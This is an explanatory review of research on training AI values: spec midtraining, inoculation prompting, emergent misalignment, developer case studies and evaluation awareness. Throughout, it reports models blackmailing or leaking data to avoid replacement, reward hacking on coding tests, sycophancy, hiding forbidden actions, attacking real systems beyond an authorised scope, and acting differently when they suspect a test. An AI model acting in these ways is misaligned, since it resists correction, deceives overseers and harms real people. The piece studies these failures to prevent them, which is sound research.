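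The method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a large and varied collection of generated documents that discuss what the spec requires and why. The model is then fine-tuned on conversations that show the intended behavior. By then, its parameters already hold information about the principles behind those conversations.

In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues wrote chat transcripts in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordability, favor American things, or just like those cheeses. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for America. They midtrained a copy of a small Llama model on each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same transcripts.

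The copies generalized differently. The one with the affordability spec consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training four times with different random seeds. Models that had the midtraining and some general instruction training but no cheese transcripts showed the spec's value less strongly than models that had both the midtraining and the transcripts.

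The result shows that a written explanation can determine how a network generalizes from its demonstrations when the transcripts alone leave that open. None of the earlier experiments with scores or rubrics tested this directly. The result does not favor one format over another, because both copies stored their values in the same kind of network and the documents were additional training data.

### Agents that learn they will be replaced

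Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In tests that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025, a language model works as a company's email agent and reads emails indicating that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential information or endangering an employee.

The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist thought about impermanence. The fine-tuning data were short exchanges of one question and one answer. The tests were well outside that distribution because they involved long documents, tools and a threat the model had to notice for itself.

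After midtraining and fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned behavior fell from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. As a baseline, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on conversations that included written reasoning, but without midtraining. This follows the supervised stage of *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason about a written specification before it answers. The baseline rates were 48 and 14 percent. Midtraining also beat this baseline when the fine-tuning conversations contained no reasoning. This could help developers who monitor a model's reasoning and would rather not train on it directly.

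Midtraining's advantage shrinks as the fine-tuning data grow. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the midtraining documents at 41 million tokens. With midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach a comparable result. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many when the examples had no reasoning and about a tenth as many when they included it. With the most data, the deliberative baseline on Qwen3 caught up, but both methods' results were then too close to zero for the test to distinguish them. These ratios also leave out the 41 million tokens of midtraining documents.

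So the documents seem to have supplied information that a much larger number of reasoned demonstrations can also supply. The tests were also more familiar to the models than they look. Their form was new, but they were about self-preservation, which was also the subject of the spec.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a negative result that suggests further limits. The experiment used a model about the size of o4-mini and 340 million tokens of stories, articles and lectures about fictional AIs. One copy of the model trained on documents in which the AIs behaved well, another trained on documents in which they behaved badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training, which included mathematics and coding but no safety training.

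On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copies ranked as one would expect. On more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained without such documents. On one chat benchmark, which tested concern for human well-being, the copy trained on badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on well-behaved AIs. On tests with agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the documents may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

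This may not conflict with the results of Li and colleagues. OpenAI's documents described how various AIs behaved, not the model's own principles, and the model was not then trained on demonstrations of good behavior that the documents could have helped it interpret. In the email tests, neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone worked nearly as well as the two together. OpenAI's reasoning training may also have removed the effect, and Li and colleagues warn that their gains might not last through a large amount of such training. Midtraining a model on a spec and then giving it OpenAI's reasoning training would help distinguish these explanations.

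### Rules, reasons and subrules

The choice between giving a model rules and explaining values to it matters if wording affects how the model generalizes. Some people prefer clear, detailed rules, because vague values may fail to constrain a model in a strange situation. Others prefer explained values, because a model that has learned the purpose of a rule can work out what to do when no rule applies. Li and colleagues attribute some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude to this disagreement, and note that people have mostly argued it on philosophical grounds.

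The experiment used three specs that shared the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules to match the length of the spec with reasons. The researchers trained Qwen models on each spec, with equal amounts of training text, and ran the email tests again.

Both additions lowered the rate of misaligned behavior. They differed more in how often they prevented what the researchers call *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policies to justify doing harm. An agent with a rule about protecting confidential data might, for instance, cite that rule as grounds for hiding evidence from an auditor. These are the rates of policy misuse in the models' reasoning, in percent:

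| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with reasons | 2 | 0 |

Giving reasons may work better here than adding subrules because a rule's purpose limits how far its wording can be stretched. If the spec explains that confidentiality protects customers, the confidentiality rule no longer justifies hiding evidence from an auditor. A subrule would block that excuse only if its writer had foreseen it.

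The experiment is evidence against bare rules, since both longer specs did better. It is weaker evidence on whether detail or explanation works better. With Qwen3, the two longer specs differed by two percentage points in policy misuse, and all the tests concerned one kind of temptation, which a writer of subrules could largely anticipate. The argument for explained values is that they help in situations nobody anticipated. To test this, researchers would have to write the subrules first and then have people who had not seen them devise the situations.

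### Giving permission to cheat

In midtraining, the explanation comes before the demonstrations. Researchers can also attach the explanation to the demonstrations, and the clearest experiments of this kind concern bad behavior.

These experiments grew out of the discovery of *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking can have a similar effect. Their models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and afterwards misbehaved on unrelated tests.

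*Inoculation prompting* is a way to limit the spread of bad behavior learned in training. Developers add an instruction during training that requests or permits the behavior, then leave it out when people use the model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in Anthropic's experiments. The method seems counterintuitive because the model still learns from examples of cheating, and the instruction encourages it to cheat.

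The usual explanation is that the instruction makes the cheating less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose a model cheats 5 percent of the time without the instruction and 90 percent of the time with it. In a simplified case where the only options are to cheat or not, each example of cheating pushes the model toward cheating in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives to cheating. That factor is 0.95 without the instruction and 0.10 with it, so the push is about nine tenths smaller. The model still learns the other things the example teaches, such as correct Python syntax, because the instruction doesn't make them less surprising.

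Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on coding problems. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model on solutions that passed the visible test case by writing the expected answer directly into the code. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on that test case, the model later cheated less and solved more problems. With two of the four prompts they tried, it solved more than it had before fine-tuning, even though every training example was a cheat. Four irrelevant instructions, such as one to avoid C#, worked much worse.

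They also checked whether the prompts that elicit a behavior most strongly before training are the best at suppressing it afterwards, as the explanation implies. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. But in the coding experiment with Qwen 2, the prompts worked even though none of them made the untrained model cheat, so reduced surprise can't be the full explanation there. The wording also mattered in ways that are hard to explain. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the effect.

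While those experiments measured whether the trained habit persisted, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) measured whether it spread to other behavior, in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on examples of reward hacking, and on odd but harmless tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets produced some emergent misalignment. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example substantially reduced it in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow habit.

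A placebo prompt that resembled a successful one but did not mention any errors in the code did not help. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also tested placebos, using three models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Strong inoculation lowered emergent misalignment from around 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent, and prompts that elicited the bad trait worked better than placebos.

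### When the misbehavior returns

Much of this success depends on the prompt at test time. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same line about a malicious, evil assistant, then asked it ordinary questions under other system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation). Innocent prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers, but not from the original model or one trained on secure code.

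In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers to questions in the same format. The researchers then added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts. In nine of ten training runs, this suppressed the persona when there was no system prompt. But when they included the line at test time, nearly every answer was "Hitler". The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates that varied a lot between runs.

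Anthropic's better results may be partly due to its use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from responses it wrote itself under the inoculation prompt, so the prompt already accounts for them. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions. When another model had written the answers, the inoculation prompt later produced misaligned responses to unrelated questions 21.6 percent of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them, the rate was 11.6 percent, and prompts with similar wording or the opposite meaning had no effect. With a DeepSeek model, the rate was 6.3 percent when the researchers removed the reasoning from the training data and 3.1 percent when they kept it.

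This may also bear on a puzzle that Alex Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, raised. Giving the model general permission to cheat worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on fixed examples required a prompt that described the particular cheat. Developers can write such a prompt only if they know in advance how the model will cheat.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, with mixed results. They trained models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families on coding tasks with loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes, all the models learned to cheat under most settings, but the cheating did not consistently lead to other misbehavior. Two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, which had learned about the loopholes from synthetic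 documents, had overall misalignment rates of 10.0 and 12.8 percent. Much of this came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rates were 39 and 65 percent. The largest GPT-OSS model showed hardly any increase in misalignment when it learned about the loopholes from the prompt.

The same group trained the small Olmo model once with each of six prompts, which ranged from forbidding the cheating to requesting it. The model learned to cheat with all six, and soonest when the prompt requested it. On two of the tests, misalignment rates were highest after training with inoculation prompts, the reverse of what Anthropic had found. The researchers call the results unclear, and one run per prompt is too few to show that inoculation increases misalignment, but the experiment provides no evidence that the method works outside Anthropic's training setup.

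Inoculation also can't teach a good behavior that the demonstrations lack. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models trained this way rarely corrected a user's false claim. Inoculation can reduce the pressure to agree with users, but in the version of this task that Wichers and colleagues used, the training examples included no disagreement to learn from because the user was always right.

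### A value, a label or a persona

The words in these experiments might affect a model in at least three ways. The model might learn the principle itself and apply it to new cases, as the cheese experiment suggests. It might treat the words as a label that accompanies some of the training data, and tie its behavior to that label regardless of what it means. Or the words might call up a kind of character the model learned about in pretraining, along with that character's other traits.

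Some of the evidence suggests that an inoculation prompt works as a label rather than through its meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated experiments from both of the original inoculation papers with prompts unrelated to the behavior, such as a fact about Venus. In several cases an irrelevant prompt also kept a trait from spreading. With insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment. Replacing the single inoculation prompt with many paraphrases removed the protection against emergent misalignment. If the model were responding to the meaning, paraphrases should have worked about as well. The experiments used small models and one run per condition, and in a different setup irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more.

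Labeling would also explain why instructions that say the opposite of the training prompt can bring the Hitler persona back. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" shares most of its distinctive words with that prompt, but a model that acted on the sentence's meaning would avoid the persona.

The placebos did not work equally well, as they should have if a prompt were only a label and could say anything. In addition, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If the bad behavior were simply tied to the prompt, restoring the prompt should have restored all of it.

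The persona explanation fits the experiment with odd tastes in music. Liking recorder solos isn't malicious, yet a line about malice in the prompt stopped the misalignment from spreading. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model infers bad intent from such data and shifts toward a worse character, unless the prompt has already accounted for the intent. A participant in the inoculation work gives a similar account in a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*. On this view, the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen a "reward hacking persona". The participant had originally expected the method to work because it made the instructions match the behavior that training rewarded.

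A cue can also work when the model learns its meaning during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Tan and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capital letters when told "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalized Spanish. With "You are Bob" in the training prompts, the model learned to use capitals but mostly did not learn to use Spanish, just as it did with an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" also reduced how much the model learned to use capitals, but the effect was weaker.

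O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, took this further with an invented word. They added the word to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model as a single new token, so that it had no associations. Then they midtrained the model on 300 million tokens of documents describing a mode, named by that word, in which AIs misbehave for research but otherwise behave well. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sporting advice, with a system prompt that placed it in this mode.

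Without the word in the prompt, the model gave risky advice 21 percent of the time and misbehaved on other tests 17 percent of the time. A control model had the same prompts during fine-tuning but no documents, and its tokenizer split the word into familiar pieces. The control's rates were 49 and 41 percent. The prompt therefore had little effect without the documents.

Documents about harmless topics also helped. In some versions, the special mode made the AI relate every question to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, and in another it changed nothing. On average, these documents reduced risky advice about 30 percent as much as the documents about misbehavior did, and about two thirds as much on the other tests. Part of the benefit may come from simply teaching the model that some behavior belongs to a special mode. The content mattered more in reinforcement learning, where the documents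 about harmless topics failed to prevent the spread.

The model also misbehaved outside the special mode. When the system prompt contained the ordinary phrase "quarantine mode" in place of the invented word, the model gave risky advice 51 percent of the time, slightly more than the control. Before the fine-tuning, the same phrase had produced no risky advice. After reinforcement learning, the model often misbehaved even when the prompt stated that it was not in the special mode. Training on more documents did not fix this kind of problem and could make results worse. With 1.8 billion tokens, the rate of risky advice was 38 percent, compared with 26 percent in a matching run with 300 million. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model trained on too many such documents learns the misbehavior better than the condition attached to it. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no documents,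 did as well or better in most comparisons.

It is still unclear what each copy learned from the documents in the cheese experiment. It may have learned a principle, or it may have learned which familiar type of person likes cream cheese. The second is possible because affordability and patriotism are both common in pretraining text, where thrifty people and patriots also hold many other opinions.

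To separate the explanations, researchers could vary that experiment by writing a spec that explains the cheese preferences by affordability but also includes opinions that thrifty people in ordinary text seldom hold. They would then fine-tune on the same transcripts. A model that had learned the principles would prefer cheap things in new areas and hold the unusual opinions too, under any neutral prompt. If the spec had only led the model to imitate a familiar character, the model would shift toward the opinions that usually go with thrift, including ones the spec rejects.

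To check for labeling, the researchers could put a fixed phrase in every fine-tuning prompt and then test the model with the phrase, without it, with a paraphrase and with its negation. If the phrase acts as a label, the preferences would depend on its exact words, and the negation would trigger them more reliably than the paraphrase. The preferences could well depend on both meaning and wording, since O'Brien and colleagues found both effects in the same model. Repeating the test with different model sizes and amounts of training would show whether the share that depends on meaning grows.

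## Reports from developers on production models

The cheese experiment and others like it used small models and short training runs. Models that companies release go through much more training, of many kinds, and any of it could strengthen or undo what they learned from a written account of values. Most of the evidence about these models comes from the companies that build them.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure in its Claude 4 models. These models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in the email-agent tests of Lynch and colleagues, where an AI can avoid being replaced by doing harm. At first, nobody at Anthropic knew the cause or whether a fix would work outside the scenarios they had tested.

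### Where Claude 4's safety training ran out

The behavior had three plausible causes. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training on other skills might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered situations like this, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues now think the third cause was largely responsible.

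Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats with a user in which the model had no tools, but in the email tests it acts on its own and has tools. The researchers suggest that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories tend to. In a test where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

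Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, then gave it ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, although the stories were not about blackmail. Pretraining therefore seems to set a language model's fallback behavior roughly as the initial entries set a table's, except that the fallback differs for each kind of situation.

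The case against the other two causes is weaker. It rests partly on the finding that misalignment kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in a model without special preparation. But those runs used only training environments aimed at harmlessness, so they can't rule out that training on coding or other skills contributed.

### Good behavior with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on scenarios like those in the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations in which an assistant has a strong goal and could reach it unethically, such as by sabotaging a rival AI. They fine-tuned the model on the resulting transcripts and measured its average rate of misbehavior across three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

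| Added training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behavior only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behavior with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

For the second row, a language-model judge removed every transcript in which the assistant took the unethical option. About 10,000 examples of the right choice, in situations very similar to the test, made only a minor difference.

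For the third row, Claude wrote its answers under a system prompt that the researchers deleted before training. The most effective prompt told Claude to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Claude made the same choices as before but also discussed its ethical obligations. Some of these comparisons gave similar results when every dataset contained 8,000 transcripts, so the difference was not due to dataset size. A refusal to sabotage a rival without reasons given is compatible with many rules, including "stick to the assigned task", and the stated reasons rule out most of them.

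Kutasov and colleagues also tried filtering the transcripts with a learned reward model instead of the judge, using the preference model from Anthropic's reinforcement learning. The results were even worse than 15 percent. They believe that this model, like Claude, was poorly calibrated about proper behavior in such settings. A judge with a written instruction therefore did better than a learned score on an unfamiliar kind of case, although the instruction described exactly what to look for and the preference model received no such description.

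The advice data in the last row look much less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold because the people responsible for the grid should do so, and it suggests ways to make approval faster. Three million tokens of such conversations improved the model's behavior as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test.

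Most of that effect came from one step in producing the data. Claude drafted an answer, then in a further pass was given the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training. The drafting prompt already encouraged answers in line with the constitution, so the improvement mostly depended on Claude checking a finished answer against the written values, rather than just having them in view while drafting.

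### Why Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model.

The model had learned what to do only in situations like the training scenarios. Similarly, if the grower added scores for 19 and 21 degrees, the greenhouse controller would become more reliable between 16 and 22 degrees, but its score for 40 degrees would be as doubtful as before. After this kind of training, a low blackmail rate on the test also no longer indicates how the model behaves in situations it has not seen. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

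Comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 is weak evidence on its own, because the models differ in size and Anthropic also made many smaller changes to its training data, environments and rewards between Claude 4 and Opus 4.5. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence because every version started from the same model. The version trained on advice scored better overall than both versions trained on near-copies of the test, and best of all the versions, on an earlier form of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a much wider range of misbehavior than the test. All the versions stored their values in the same kind of network, so the advantage came from the training text, not a change of format.

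### Documents about the constitution

The Anthropic team also trained models on generated documents about the principles themselves, as Li and colleagues did with model spec midtraining. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The rate was still falling when the set reached 350 million tokens. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because the models started from a different point and were tested only for blackmail.

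Models learned the content of the constitution better from the documents than from chats with the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts about the world mainly from document-like text, whereas chats about unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up. They say they do not fully understand the difference.

Adding about 12,000 stories to the mix reduced misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and their narration described how an AI character set boundaries or kept its composure. It is unclear whether this psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

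The models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, so learning to recite it without acting on it was not the main outcome. But the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and Opus 4.5 still does. They seem to have learned some of what was in the documents as knowledge about a character they do not fully adopt, one of the possibilities the cheese experiment left open.

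The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness, a stage that OpenAI's midtraining experiment did not include. Anthropic has applied its methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.5 scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that this score covers a finite set of tests and does not guarantee safety elsewhere.

### Rewards for beneficial behavior at OpenAI

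In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get the same breadth by changing rewards. They replaced 5 percent of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They gave a second model the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

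On 53 tests built independently of this data, the first model did better on 44, and its average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

A stricter experiment limited the new conversations to health. The model still did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 points on average. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, for example, rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Conversely, a model whose new conversations excluded health and science improved on tests of medical and mental-health advice.

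The rewards for the added conversations were based on written criteria. A language model generated each conversation from descriptions of a trait and a subject area, and each conversation had its own list of what a good response should do and avoid. In one, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier and asks about it. Under the criteria, a good response retracts the claim, invents no citations, distinguishes Crohn's disease from ulcerative colitis, and offers only claims that the user can check.

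So the values were expressed in words during training and in the model's parameters afterwards. The paper does not specify what applied the criteria. This matters because a policy can learn to exploit a weak interpreter of the criteria, as in the experiments on rubric hacking. However, the model improved on a wide range of tests with other graders, so it is unlikely that this happened on a large scale.

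Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model trained with the trait criteria improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore depended on what was rewarded, not just on the conversations. To test whether writing the reward out as criteria also helped, OpenAI would have needed another run in which an ordinary reward model learned the same preferences from scores or comparisons.

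### How much of the gain was better judgment

A model can do well on many safety tests by refusing more often. On the alignment tests, the trained model refused 23.9 percent of the time and the baseline refused 13.2 percent. In everyday chats, the rates were 2.7 and 1.5 percent. When Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only the cases where neither model refused, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

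But seven of those 20 tests measured the trained traits directly, and they account for most of the gain. On the other 13, the average gain was 0.06. The difference was almost zero on one test for signs of deception in the model's reasoning and on another for scheming. Leaving out refusals may hide real improvements, because refusing was sometimes the right response. Even so, the model's responses when it does answer seem to have improved less than the headline figure suggests.

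The gains were also smaller on realistic tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real conversations with OpenAI's products, and the trained model did better on 14 of them. The average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, compared with an implied average of about 11.5 on the other 37. The models may already have done well on realistic material and had less room to improve, or part of the larger gain may have depended on the other tests being artificial.

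How far these tests were from the training data is also debatable. A health conversation and a coding task have little in common on the surface, but both can reward honesty about what one has done. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this overlap as part of their hypothesis that many kinds of good behavior depend on a few broad traits. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests correlated more than chance would predict, but only weakly (0.107 on average). A few broad traits may therefore explain some of the transfer, even if some new situations are still unlike the training data.

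The trained model was also harder to corrupt. A prompt that told the models to give bad medical advice lowered the baseline's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both responded about equally to a prompt that asked for careful advice. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on harmful medical answers, which damaged general alignment much less after the trait training. But the comparison model had not gone through this reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection.

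### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind came from a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than written criteria. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In a second post in May, it added that the update had introduced the ratings-based reward, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

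People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that pleases them, whether or not it is good for them. Such ratings are informative as one signal among several, but optimizing for them favors responses that please people more and more, much as a straight-line value function favors ever higher temperatures. OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it, as expected, since training had rewarded something close to their approval. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy.

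OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, but it had no effect on the update because neither the new reward nor the release tests enforced it. A reward that included the instruction as a criterion might have caught the problem if its interpreter could recognize flattery. We can't tell from this case, partly because the same update changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI concluded that changes that looked harmless individually may have caused the problem together.

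### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published seven months after the company's case history, is less reassuring. It reports that Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems and had tried to hide forbidden actions.

This is consistent with the case history, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their data and presented the ones that generalized surprisingly well. Their successes therefore don't show what alignment training usually achieves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more evidence that good fixes exist. AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and the best methods carried over to a test they had not been tuned on, to longer conversations, and to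 models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already had good measures of all ten failures, and they don't have good measures of what a production model will do in a situation nobody has considered.

Several incidents in 2026 were unforeseen in this way. The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by giving it internet access and asking it to retrieve data from a simulated network. Anthropic had intentionally provided the model without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and similar ones to poor operational security and to two failings in the models: motivated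 reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both failings resemble what the constitution documents and the training on reasons were supposed to prevent.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 but has looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic rated its misalignment risk as "low", the same as its predecessor's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" after the incidents.

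When a new model does better on a test than the one before it, the cause is hard to identify because successive models differ in many aspects of their training. If the training included scenarios much like the test, the improvement could be as narrow as Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate.

### Developers as their own judges

In most of these studies, the company that trained the model also chose the tests and reported the results. At Anthropic, Claude wrote much of the training data, revised it and graded it against the constitution. If Claude misreads some part of the constitution, the training data and the audit may well share the mistake, and the model would then score well for repeating it.

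Outside checks exist but are limited. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research before its release, but not its values. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the "low" rating for misalignment, but complained that Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds are "a function of vibes" because the company collects a lot of data without stating in advance which numbers would change its conclusion.

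### Models that suspect a test

Even with independent judges, a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of cases when it suspects a test and in 20 percent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of test runs, its measured rate will be 2.9 percent. A model that misbehaves 2.9 percent of the time regardless of suspicion would get the same result, but the first model would misbehave about seven times as often in real use, where it would not suspect a test.

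Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models' suspicion that they are being tested affects what they do. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores how strongly awareness of a test influenced a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the score passed the threshold for influencing a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behavior. Without those estimates, readers can't tell how far to discount the good results.

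Reading what the model writes is becoming a less useful way to detect whether it suspects a test. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so it may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already listed as a limitation the possibility that awareness of being tested is more common than the company believes.

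Models also make the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they broke into real systems.

Claude's constitution addresses both mistakes by asking for "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed", and by advising Claude to act as if the consequences may be real. Ordinary tests are a poor way to check for this consistency, because they mostly show how a model behaves when it suspects a test. Developers also need cases in which the model suspects nothing, such as those in OpenAI's tests built from real conversations. They could also give a model the same task with and without the details that make it look artificial, and report how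 much its behavior changes.
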